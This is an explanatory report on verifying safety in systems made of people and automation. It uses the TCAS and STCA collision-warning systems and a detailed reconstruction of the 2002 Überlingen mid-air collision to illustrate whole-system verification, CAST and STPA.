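# Verifying Work Systems Made of People and Automation

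## Why a safe work system needs more than safe parts

A work system is the people, automation, tools, procedures, places and organisation that together do a job. Examples include an air traffic control centre and the aircraft it handles, a hospital ward, the control room of a nuclear power station, and a fleet of driverless taxis with the staff who supervise them remotely. Such systems stay safe largely because their parts monitor and correct one another. For example, a nurse queries a dose, a computer warns of falling pressure, or a co-pilot catches a wrong altitude. Verifying a work system means showing that this mutual correction works well enough, even on days when some of it is missing. Engineers know how to test a radar or a piece of software, but a system in which a tired person has to hear the software's warning and act on it is harder to test, and the methods are less settled.

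An *unsafe state* is a condition that will lead to harm unless someone or something corrects it in time. For example, two aircraft flying level at the same height towards the same point are in an unsafe state even when they are many miles apart and both working perfectly. A *check* is any person, device or rule that can detect or correct another part's failure, such as an air traffic controller (hereafter "controller") watching a radar screen, or a rule that pilots repeat each instruction back. An *alert* is a signal from automation that is meant to make a person aware of an unsafe state but does not itself correct it.

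*Verification* means showing that a system or design meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that the requirements, or a model of the work, fit the real work and its purpose. For example, if a warning light is required to come on within two seconds, an engineer can quickly verify that it does. Validation includes finding out whether anyone looks at the panel at three in the morning. That depends on *work practice*, which is how people actually do the job, as distinct from the written procedure. *Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013), a NASA study of air traffic control, draws much the same distinction and adds that validating a model of people at work requires observing those people for a long time.

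### Two systems that warn of a collision

Controllers keep aircraft apart by watching radar and giving pilots instructions over the radio. Their routine work includes noticing converging paths early and moving one of the aircraft. Two automatic systems serve as backups if this work fails.

Short-term conflict alert (STCA) runs on the ground. It gives the controller a visual and an audible alert when two aircraft are getting too close (Rungta, Brat and colleagues, *Aviation Safety*, 2013). The controller still has to decide what to do and radio a pilot.

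The airborne collision avoidance system, TCAS, is carried on the aircraft and uses signals from transponders, the radio devices with which aircraft answer radar. SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2025) stresses that TCAS works independently of ground equipment. Its central quantity is tau, which a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing defines as the time in seconds to the closest point of approach. In the simplest case, tau is distance divided by closing speed, so two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 750 knots have a tau of 48 seconds.

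For jets at cruising height, TCAS gives its first alert, a traffic advisory (TA), some 48 seconds before the predicted collision, and the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds it gives a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb or descend, and pilots are to respond at once unless doing so would endanger the flight. It gives no RA if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart sideways. To choose the direction, TCAS checks whether climbing or descending would produce an adequate vertical gap, between 300 and 700 feet in the FAA's briefing. If both would, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's height. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

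TCAS is now standard equipment on airliners. A European Union (2025) regulation requires either TCAS II version 7.1 or the newer ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers.

### From danger to action

An alert prevents harm only if every step in a sequence succeeds. Equipment must sense the danger, and automation must issue the alert. A person must then notice the alert, understand it, and tell whoever can act, and that person must act. In a hospital, for example, a monitor may detect a patient's falling oxygen level and sound an alarm, but the nurse who hears it and interprets it correctly may still have to reach the doctor who can change the treatment.

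TCAS has a shorter chain than STCA because its alert goes straight to the pilots, which is much of its value when half a minute remains. But the pilots still have to interpret the alert correctly. In version 7.0, the designers used one RA, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. SKYbrary's article on *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The equipment had detected the danger and issued the alert, and the pilots had noticed it and acted, but their action made the situation worse. Version 7.1 replaced the wording with "Level off, level off", which the FAA presents in its booklet on that version as a clearer way to call for a reduction in vertical speed.

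A complete chain can also be too slow. Let $T$ be the time between the moment when the danger becomes detectable and the moment of harm, and let $m$ be the time that the physical correction needs, such as the seconds an aircraft takes to move clear once the pilot has begun the manoeuvre. Each step adds a delay $d$, and the correction succeeds only if

$$d_{\text{sense}} + d_{\text{alert}} + d_{\text{notice}} + d_{\text{understand}} + d_{\text{tell}} + d_{\text{act}} < T - m$$

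The right-hand side of the condition is the time available. In an example with invented numbers, the danger becomes detectable 90 seconds before a predicted collision and the aircraft needs 20 seconds to move clear, which leaves 70 seconds for everything else.

| Step (invented delays, in seconds) | Ordinary night | Every step at its permitted limit | Controller at another desk |
|---|---|---|---|
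| Radar senses the conflict | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Ground system issues an alert | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Controller notices | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Controller understands | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Controller reaches the pilot by radio | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Pilot acts | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **45** | **78** | **75** |
| Time available | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On the ordinary night, the correction comes with 25 seconds to spare. If every step takes as long as its specification allows, the correction comes 8 seconds late, even though no part has failed and every component test would pass. When the controller is at another desk, five of the six steps are as quick as on the ordinary night, and the equipment behaves exactly the same.

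A designer could recover the missing seconds by shortening almost any step in the table. But somebody has to add up the times first, and nobody responsible for only one step has that job. Real delays also vary, unlike the fixed numbers in the table. A busy controller is likely to notice late and to take longer to get through on the radio, so long delays tend to occur together.

### How correct parts make an unsafe whole

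Timing is the easier half of the problem. Two chains can each finish in time and still defeat one another.

Controllers and TCAS both give instructions to pilots. About 13 seconds separate TCAS's traffic advisory (TA) from its resolution advisory (RA). During those seconds the pilots know that another aircraft is near, but TCAS has not yet told them how to avoid it, and a controller who has just noticed the conflict may well do so. If the RA then contradicts the controller, the crew will already be manoeuvring on the controller's urgent instruction. Contradictory instructions of this kind preceded the collision of two jets over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002.

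Clancey and colleagues argue that certification left this possibility open because it treated TCAS as if it flew the aircraft. Unlike an autopilot, which moves the controls, TCAS advises a pilot, who also hears from a controller and other crew members and has his own judgement. On their account, TCAS therefore has to get pilots to take its advice, as well as detect aircraft and compute advice that is safe. The mathematics of aircraft in flight covers the computing but almost none of the persuading. A resolution advisory also depends on people the crew cannot see. Whether "Climb" is safe depends partly on what the pilots of the other aircraft are doing, whereas a "Pull up!" warning concerns only one aircraft.

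The rules of the job add to the difficulty. *Authority* is the right and the means to decide or act, and *responsibility* is being answerable for the result. Under the TCAS guidance that Clancey and colleagues quote, a controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft once an RA is in progress, and must not try to change their paths once a pilot has reported it. Until that report comes over the radio, the controller does not know about the RA, so for some seconds he can go on giving instructions in good faith after his responsibility has ended. The pilots must follow the RA but also remain responsible for the flight, because TCAS does not detect an aircraft without a working transponder and an RA can conflict with the need to stay clear of high ground. Each of these rules is sensible on its own, but together they can leave a crew choosing between conflicting instructions from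 the controller and TCAS with half a minute left.

Clancey and colleagues conclude that verification has to include the entire work system. It must establish that some part of the system will cope when alerting or communication equipment fails, and when people do not notice, understand or communicate an unsafe situation. For example, they recommend that controllers have a way to know when the optical part of STCA is not working. Otherwise, the screen looks the same whether there is no conflict or the alert has failed.

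Rungta and colleagues, who worked on the same NASA model, argue that safety comes partly from people and machines predictably carrying out the tasks designers assign them. It also comes from "checks and balances" that keep the system working through failures and disturbances. If that is right, showing that each part does its job is not enough to show that the system is safe. A verifier also has to examine *degraded operation*, when some equipment, staff or information is missing, to find out whether the remaining parts still catch errors.

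Clancey and colleagues write that their research "shows clearly" that the whole work system must be included, but the evidence is thinner than that wording suggests. It consists of one accident, analysed ten years later, and a simulation whose verification they left outside the project's scope. One well-documented accident seems enough to show that certifying the parts is insufficient. It cannot show how many accidents whole-system verification would prevent, or that anyone applying it in the 1990s would have found this particular conflict. They believe that the double function of TCAS would have been obvious beforehand to anyone who looked at the total system. They may be right, since two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after a similar conflict of instructions, but that is easy to say in hindsight.

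### The case for verifying parts first

Kuchar and Drumm offer a respectable opposing view in a 2007 analysis of TCAS, which Clancey and colleagues quote. Kuchar and Drumm point out that an advisory system cannot prevent an accident if pilots do not follow its advice. Their main question about Überlingen is why TCAS did not reverse its RAs as the situation got worse, and they recommend better logic and better pilot training. Clancey and colleagues would rather ask why the controller did not know that TCAS had intervened, and how hard it is for a crew to follow a computer's instruction to change course seconds after a person in authority has told them the opposite.

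Later changes to TCAS show that improving a component can help more than Clancey and colleagues allow. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse a resolution advisory (RA) when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, which could happen when one crew was following a controller. Version 7.1 has reversal logic for this situation, including, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the case in which one aircraft manoeuvres contrary to its own RA. This better part repaired a weakness of the whole system, but engineers could only write the requirement for it after somebody had taken seriously the possibility that a pilot would obey the controller. The new logic also gives the controller no information about what is happening.

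Cost is the more practical argument for testing components. The traditional way to test people and automation together is to put real controllers in front of simulated traffic. Rungta and colleagues, who favour whole-system methods, acknowledge that these studies run in real time, are expensive, are difficult to run with many controllers, and cover only a restricted set of behaviours. A component test costs less, and an engineer can repeat it a thousand times under the same conditions, whereas a controller who has already been through a scenario may respond differently the next time. Component results also apply more widely. A certified TCAS design goes into aircraft all over the world, while ground systems, as Rungta and colleagues observe, often need adapting at each new site, so the ground part of any whole-system result needs checking again there.

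Testing the parts is still necessary. If a simulated night shift ends in a collision and nobody has tested the radar software, the result is almost impossible to interpret, because the fault might lie in the staffing, the procedure or the code. Rungta and colleagues argue that because problems are easier to fix when designers find them early, designers should also model the whole system before anyone builds it.

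A work system still needs verification after all its parts have passed their tests. John Rushby, a computer scientist whom Clancey and colleagues cite on certification, grants that his own colleagues might prefer to certify each component separately, but argues that many hazards come from unanticipated interactions among supposedly separate systems, often set off by a fault in one of them. A component test also helps the next stage by identifying the conditions under which its result holds. TCAS separates two aircraft provided that both transponders work, both crews respond promptly, and nobody persuades either crew to do the opposite of what TCAS instructs. Whoever verifies the whole work system has to find out how often those conditions fail and what happens when they do.

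## Reconstructing the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. The Boeing was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. The Swiss air traffic control centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft, as Germany had delegated that airspace to it.

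The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) investigated the collision for almost two years. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) is the main source on what happened and a good example of how to reconstruct an accident. The method is to collect the records, align their times to one clock, list what each party could see, hear and know at each moment, mark each check as working, degraded or absent, and note whatever remains unexplained.

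### Collecting the records

Each aircraft carried a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, and investigators had read all four by the fifth day. The impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the memory chip in the Tupolev's survived, and investigators read it bit by bit. Because TCAS receives the altitude of nearby aircraft, that chip also held the Boeing's altitudes. Investigators also had radar data, radio recordings and telephone logs from the ground, and they interviewed the controller four times.

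Investigators had poorer evidence from the control room than from the cockpits, where the pilots' speech was recorded. Zurich recorded the output of its main radar computer but not the backup picture that the controller was using that night. The system kept no log of whether the audible STCA was switched on, and no microphone recorded the sounds of the room. Much of what the controller saw and heard therefore has to be reconstructed from his own account. The BFU later recommended recording both the controllers' displays and the background sound at their desks.

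### Putting everything on one clock

All times here are in UTC, which the BFU also uses. Local time was two hours ahead, so the collision at 21:35:32 appears as 23:35 in many other accounts. "FL360" means flight level 360, or 36,000 feet on the standard altimeter setting.

| Time (UTC) | Before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:26:36 | 8:56 | Zurich clears the Boeing to climb to FL360 |
| 21:29:50 | 5:42 | The Boeing reaches FL360 |
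| 21:30:11 | 5:21 | The Tupolev crew calls Zurich, also at FL360 |
| 21:33:03 | 2:29 | The Tupolev crew starts discussing an aircraft on its TCAS display |
| 21:33:24 | 2:08 | STCA alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany |
| 21:33:36 | 1:56 | Karlsruhe starts telephoning Zurich |
| 21:34:30 | 1:02 | The Boeing's copilot hands over the controls to go to the lavatory |
| 21:34:37 | 0:55 | Zurich's main telephone system works again |
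| 21:34:42 | 0:50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory (TA) |
| 21:34:49 | 0:43 | The Zurich controller begins ordering the Tupolev down to FL350 |
| 21:34:56 | 0:36 | The order ends; TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | 0:32 | The audible STCA sounds in Zurich |
| 21:35:03 | 0:29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 0:22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to increase its descent |
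| 21:35:12 | 0:20 | The controller gives the Tupolev crew the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 21:35:19 | 0:13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | 0:08 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | 0:00 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Accounts of the accident differ on how long the controller's order preceded the resolution advisories (RAs). The gap is seven seconds if measured from the start of the order but practically zero from its end, because the order took almost eight seconds to speak.

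Simple arithmetic can test such a timeline. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, at which 7 nautical miles take 35.5 seconds, so the distance between them should have fallen below 7 miles at about 21:34:56, which is the time the BFU gives. The BFU also puts the aircraft 13.6 miles apart when the Boeing's copilot handed over, but times this at 21:34:24 in one place and 21:34:30 in another. By the same calculation, the distance fits the earlier time. Most likely, he announced he was leaving at 21:34:24 and completed the handover six seconds later.

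Errors of a few seconds can change who seems to be at fault. The aviation journalist David Learmount reported two early accounts of how long the Tupolev's pilot took to begin descending after the order. Skyguide, the company that runs the Zurich centre, said 30 seconds, and the BFU said 14 in its statement of 4 July 2002. These figures made the crew look slow, but according to the final report, the descent began about seven seconds after the controller started to speak. He was speaking for nearly all of that time, so the crew reacted almost at once.

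### What the controller could see and hear

Zurich had two controllers on the night shift. When traffic thinned out, one of them usually went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance, which management had known about and tolerated for years. That night, one controller left at about 21:15. The other stayed with one assistant, who was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians had arrived a few minutes earlier to change how the centre divided up its upper airspace. By 21:18 they had cut the link between the main radar computer and the controllers' screens, which now ran in a "fallback mode". The screens still showed aircraft, but the system no longer matched new ones to their flight plans, and the optical STCA no longer worked. The required distance between aircraft at the same height rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The controller remembered the 7 miles but did not realise that he had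 lost the optical STCA. The screen did not show this, and the written instructions for the work did not state it explicitly. Neither controller had read those instructions, although they were required to.

The technicians also needed the main telephone system. The controller refused at first, then gave it up at 21:23 after a departing system manager assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and that the backup was available.

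Then a delayed Airbus A320 appeared, bound for Friedrichshafen, a nearby regional airport. Neither controller had known about it when the second one went to rest. To handle its approach, the remaining controller opened the neighbouring workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar picture on a different scale, and rolled his chair between the two workstations. He had to tell Friedrichshafen that the Airbus was coming, but the backup telephone was faulty and all seven of his attempts failed. Meanwhile, the Tupolev crew had reported being at FL360, 21 seconds after the Boeing levelled off there. The two aircraft were still about 64 miles apart, and the controller did not notice the conflict.

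When he did notice, he told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. They began to descend but did not answer, so he repeated the order. He then told them the traffic was at their 2 o'clock (ahead and to the right), but the Boeing was at their 10 o'clock (ahead and to the left). He saw the Tupolev descending, assumed the conflict was resolved, and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called twice. His radar display updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, within the normal tolerance for level flight at FL360. The next update came eight seconds before the collision.

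### What the others knew

Karlsruhe, the German centre that was to take over the Boeing next, had both aircraft on its radar and a working STCA. Its controllers tried Zurich's direct line eleven times and heard an engaged tone at first and a ringing tone later. Nobody had told them that Zurich was switching its telephones off. In Swissinfo's *German controllers tried to alert Swiss before crash*, a Karlsruhe spokesman dates the calls to two minutes before the accident, consistent with the BFU's timeline. Karlsruhe could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but its rules required controllers to coordinate with the responsible centre before intervening outside their own area, and they could not reach Zurich. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast, because a warning would have confused everyone and perhaps neither crew was listening on that frequency.

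The Tupolev had five men in the cockpit. An instructor in the right-hand seat was in command, the captain he was supervising flew the aircraft, and a copilot with no assigned duties sat behind them. The crew had watched the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and had already seen its lights when the traffic advisory sounded. The instructor called for a descent while the controller was still speaking. When TCAS issued a climb command, the copilot pointed this out. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second order ended the discussion. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS issued "increase climb", but the crew kept descending until the last seconds.

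In the Boeing, the captain was alone at the controls when his RA came, and he began to descend within about two seconds. He could hear the controller's order to the Tupolev, but the RA sounded during the last second of that order, and from then on he had to attend to it. The copilot was back in his seat by 21:35:10. As soon as the frequency was free, both pilots began to report their descent at the same moment, which made the first words unintelligible. The rest of the report coincided with a call from the Airbus on the controller's other loudspeaker.

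| Fact | Zurich controller | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Karlsruhe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft are in conflict | Shortly before 21:34:49 | Saw traffic from 21:33:03, at their own height by 21:34:38 | Alerted to traffic at 21:34:42 | From 21:33:24 |
| Zurich has no optical STCA | No | No | No | No |
| Zurich's main telephones are off | Yes, but not that they were back at 21:34:37 | No | No | No |
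| The controller has ordered the Tupolev down | Yes | Yes | Captain could hear it; copilot had no headset on | Unknown |
| TCAS has told the Tupolev to climb | No | Yes | No | No |
| TCAS has told the Boeing to descend | No; missed the report at 21:35:19 | No reaction to the report | Yes | No |

Nobody knew of both RAs, because each crew heard only its own and TCAS had no automatic link to the ground. A pilot who knew that the two units coordinate could have inferred the other crew's instruction, but the BFU suspects that the Tupolev's commander did not know TCAS well enough to do so.

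### Marking the checks

| Check | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Second controller | Absent | Resting in the lounge |
| Paper flight strips | Degraded | Gave no common crossing point, and both aircraft were flying direct routes |
| Radar picture | Degraded | No automatic matching to flight plans; two screens at different scales |
| Optical STCA | Absent | Lost in fallback mode |
| Audible STCA | Degraded | Sounded once, and nobody heard it |
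| Karlsruhe's warning | Degraded | Detected the conflict but could not get through |
| Pilots' lookout | Degraded | Lights visible, but height and closing speed impossible to judge at night |
| TCAS in both aircraft | Working | Gave its alerts as designed |
| Boeing's report of its RA | Degraded | Busy frequency and overlapping calls |

Some of these marks depend on judgement. Later tests found no fault in the audible STCA, so an engineer checking components would mark it as working. It is marked as degraded here because nobody heard it. A mark may also change with time. Zurich's main telephones came back into service at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller. Four calls came in before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe, and he answered none. He was busy with the two aircraft and then the Airbus, and as far as he knew the telephones were still off.

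Zurich had rules for a controller working alone during the day, which the BFU reprints in the appendices that open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. They required properly working radar and communications, an operational optical STCA and a supervisor monitoring the traffic. The rules did not apply to the night shift, which met none of the three conditions.

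### Recording what stays unexplained

The BFU could not establish why nobody heard the audible STCA, or whether the Boeing's TCAS display was set to a range that would have shown the Tupolev before the copilot left his seat. It gives several possible reasons why the Tupolev commander followed the controller, including trust in controllers and reservations about TCAS, but does not choose between them.

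The flight data recorder shows to the second when the Tupolev's captain moved the control column, but not why. At 21:35:02, six seconds after the RA to climb, he pulled it back. He may have been starting to obey TCAS, but the BFU thinks it more likely that he was moderating a descent he had begun rather sharply. Three seconds later, after the controller's second order had begun, he pushed the column forward again.

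The BFU report also contradicts itself in places. According to one passage, the controller could see the Boeing's descent from the update at 21:35:12 onward, but a more detailed passage explains why he could not have read it until 21:35:24. The later time seems right because the first update was still within tolerance. An analyst should keep both versions in the file, since conclusions about what the controller should have noticed may depend on which is correct.

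### Hindsight bias

When the controller returned to the Airbus at about 21:35:15, he knew that he had found a conflict and given an order, that the Tupolev's crew had acknowledged it and was descending, and that another crew was waiting for him. His return looks like negligence to anyone reading the timeline above, who knows from the first row that the two aircraft will collide. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable than it was once one knows the outcome.

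A timeline for each party limits this bias because the analyst has to write down what information was available to that person at each moment and judge the decision on that alone. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) starts with a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. The BFU's chapter on human factors takes a similar approach and concludes that, from the Tupolev commander's position, it is understandable that he thought his decision was correct.

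One limit of the method is that information can be available without anyone taking it in. Both aircraft were on both of the controller's screens for about three minutes, and a reader who finds this in a column headed "could see" may take it to mean three minutes of warning. The analyst also picks the rows already knowing which facts mattered, so the tables leave out many other things the controller had to attend to.

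The controller can still be faulted under this method. The BFU holds that regular monitoring of the upper airspace should have revealed the conflict to him, and that judgement relies only on what was on his own screen.

### Where three states disagreed

Bahrain, Russia and Switzerland each asked the BFU to publish positions that differed from its own, and it published them without comment. The United States submitted only editorial corrections.

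Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted the analysis to be based solely on the human-factors findings. It argued that the BFU's conclusions could give the impression that individuals were to blame for their failures, when their surroundings had "conspired against them". It asked why management, which had planned the night's work, had not briefed everyone and kept two controllers at their desks. It also wanted the conclusions to cover how the Tupolev crew worked together before the traffic advisory, when they could already see a conflict developing.

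Russia put more weight on the false traffic position. It argued that the Tupolev crew could not follow the RA to climb because they were by then at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at FL360. The timeline only partly supports this. The RA came at 21:34:56, when the descent had barely begun, and the controller mentioned FL360 about 16 seconds later. His message cannot explain the crew's original decision, though it may well help explain why they stuck to it.

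Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision, because they heard three orders to descend and the Tupolev crew's reply. The transcript contains two orders to descend and a traffic message. Only the captain could have heard the first order, and acting on it would have meant disobeying his own RA. The BFU found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly, and FlightGlobal reported this under the headline *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

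Switzerland wanted to add as a further immediate cause that the Tupolev descended through FL350, the height the controller had assigned, at about 1,900 feet per minute. The collision happened 110 feet below that level. Had the Tupolev levelled off exactly at FL350, the Boeing might have passed 110 feet beneath it, which would still have been a near miss.

Each of the three states shifts blame away from the people it had most reason to defend. Their arguments may still be right, and I think Bahrain's complaint about management is the strongest of the three.

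### What a few seconds would have changed

The record best supports the "what if" claims that depend only on speeds and distances. The BFU calculates that an order at 21:33:49, a minute earlier than the real one, would have preserved the required separation. The order took seven seconds to speak and a normal descent of 1,000 feet takes a minute, so the descent would have ended at exactly 21:34:56, with no margin for a slow reply.

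The optical STCA would have appeared on both of the controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. He would then have had about 47 seconds to notice it, understand it and start speaking before the last moment for a normal descent. The BFU is confident that he would have prevented the conflict, which is a plausible but untested prediction about a busy man. If he had been able to answer Karlsruhe's first call, he would have had at most 13 seconds to do the same, although a later order could still have prevented the collision itself.

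Either set of instructions would probably have worked alone. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter for the investigation and found that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU also judges that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev was 1,110 feet below FL360 at impact, so a Boeing still in level flight would have passed well above it.

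The BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. If so, an order a few seconds later might have been safer than the one he gave. The evidence is weak because the assumption depends on what a particular commander would have done, and his operations manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS resolution advisory.

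Before the alerts, the Boeing was flying only about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so under the TCAS rule of avoiding a crossing, the Boeing's RA was to descend. If the Boeing had been 50 feet above the Tupolev, the same rule would presumably have had the Tupolev descend, as the controller was ordering.

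## Finding missing checks and writing requirements

A reconstruction shows which checks were degraded or absent on one night, but it is unreliable for finding checks that nobody ever built. The record of Überlingen includes the optical STCA because Zurich normally had one, but it doesn't include a screen showing controllers the resolution advisories (RAs), since Zurich had no such screen. To find such a gap, an analyst has to model the control that should exist and compare it with what was there.

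### Accidents as failures of control

Older accident models describe an accident as a chain of events. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example in which moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure people. An engineer can break the chain at any link, for instance by using thicker metal.

Chains of events can explain accidents in which something breaks, but the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed although all its parts worked as specified. The sensors in its landing legs gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, which was normal for those sensors. The software requirements left this out, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

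Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its main source is her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. People, software, managers and regulators enforce the constraints by giving commands and watching the results. Leveson calls every such decision-maker a "controller", but this report uses "control element" to avoid confusion with air traffic controllers.

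Harris and Li (2010), in *An Extension of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, list four things a control element needs, drawn from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe it. When the Zurich controller repeated his order to the Tupolev, his goal was to separate the aircraft, and he had a radio to direct them. But his model of the situation included neither RA, and he had no way to observe them.

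### Working backwards with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies STAMP to past accidents. The analyst collects the facts, names the constraint that the system violated, and draws the control structure that should have enforced it. The analyst then records the responsibilities, actions, and available information of each person or device in that structure, and why each action was reasonable at the time. The last steps are to look for problems that involve several control elements, such as poor coordination, and to write recommendations.

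On one link, the controller and TCAS both advised the Tupolev's crew. The controller was responsible for keeping the aircraft 7 nautical miles apart. He repeated his order to descend seven seconds after the RAs because, as far as he knew, nobody else was instructing the crew. TCAS had to create a vertical gap, and its inputs included the heights of both aircraft but nothing a controller had said. The crew had to choose between the controller's order and the RA. Harris and Li report that Bashkirian Airlines, which operated the Tupolev, had no simulator with TCAS, so the pilots had no practical experience of responding to an RA.

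Each account is reasonable on its own. Together, they show that two sources could command the height of one aircraft and neither could detect the other's command. When the commands contradicted each other, the crew had to resolve the conflict with 36 seconds left.

The analyst then goes up a level and asks why nobody had settled the matter in advance. The BFU found that the rules and instructions on TCAS, from international regulations down to operators' manuals, were incomplete and partly contradictory. CAST has no natural stopping point here. The analyst could go on to ask why the regulators wrote the rules that way, but the answers get more speculative with each level.

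### Working forwards with STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same model on a design, before any accident. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses, which are whatever the people concerned find unacceptable, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For this link, the loss is people's lives and the hazard is that two aircraft in flight violate the minimum separation. "TCAS fails" is not a hazard because it is only one possible cause of that violation. The handbook bans the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions because the analyst has to specify what is unsafe. It also advises keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

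By this definition, the hazard at Überlingen began only 36 seconds before the collision, when the two aircraft lost minimum separation. They had begun converging at the same height about five minutes earlier, but that convergence is one of the causes the analyst looks for later.

A hazard can be inverted to give a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft lose the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep it. A second constraint is that if they do lose it, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Neither constraint mentions TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, because naming a solution this early could hide a better one.

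The second step is to draw the control structure. Commands go down, feedback goes up, and an arrow means only that a command can be sent, not that anyone will obey it. For the link between the controller, TCAS and a crew, it looks like this as a table:

| From | To | What passes | Means in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Crew | Instruction to climb, descend or turn | Voice radio |
| Crew | Controller | Acknowledgement, report of an RA | Voice radio, one speaker at a time |
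| Radar | Controller | Position and height | Screen, updated every 12 seconds |
| TCAS | Crew | RA | Display and spoken alert |
| TCAS | The other aircraft's TCAS | Direction of its RA | Automatic |
| TCAS | Controller | News of an RA | None |
| Controller | TCAS | Instruction just given | None |

Anyone who drew this diagram in the 1990s could have seen the last two rows. Leveson and Thomas write that a drawing alone can make some flaws "painfully obvious", including two control elements that can send conflicting commands and cannot detect the conflict.

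In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Controller's instruction | TCAS's RA |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | None, while two aircraft converge at one height | None, although the aircraft will nearly collide |
| Given in the wrong situation | "Descend", to a crew whose RA is to climb | An RA that reduces the vertical gap |
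| Given at the wrong time | So late that an RA comes before the aircraft is clear | Too late for the crew to get clear |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply to a single spoken order | Removed before the conflict is over |

The right-hand column follows Leveson (2004), who applied STPA to TCAS in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. Neither her four entries for TCAS nor her five for the pilot mention the controller. The controller enters the analysis when the analyst studies the other control elements and looks for causes, one of which is poor coordination between two sources of commands.

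Each entry must state the real situation and leave out what anyone believes about it. "The controller tells a crew to descend while its RA is to climb" is correct. Adding "because he does not know about the RA" would mix in a cause, and the analyst might then overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, which may be true, but the analyst still has to identify the situations from knowledge of the work.

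The last step is to write causal scenarios. For the controller's order to descend, the analyst asks how his picture could have been wrong:

- The feedback does not exist. TCAS sends nothing to the ground.
- The feedback comes too late. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the RA, once the frequency was free.
- The feedback arrives but looks normal. The radar update at 21:35:12 still showed the Boeing within the tolerance for level flight.

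Problems can also arise in how a command is sent and acknowledged. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller's first order without answering, so the controller repeated it. The repetition ended the cockpit discussion about the RA and added to the pressure to disobey TCAS.

Scenarios for the crew need more care because they depend on what people were thinking. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin suggested soon after the accident that the controller's false "2 o'clock" position made the crew suspect a third aircraft that TCAS was not showing. He writes in *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* that the BFU's final report confirmed this. Ladkin's scenario is a good one for a design review, but the crew heard the false position 16 seconds after the RA, so it can explain only why they kept descending.

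Another scenario, from Harris and Li, conflicts with the geometry of the encounter. They report that under Russian rules the left-hand aircraft of a converging pair descends and the right-hand one climbs, and they say that the Tupolev descended accordingly. But the Tupolev was the right-hand aircraft, with the Boeing on its left, so the rule would have had it climb, as TCAS advised. The rule would have required a descent only if the Boeing had been on the right, where the false position put it. Checking each scenario against the reconstruction is worthwhile because a plausible but wrong one leads to a requirement that does not fix the problem.

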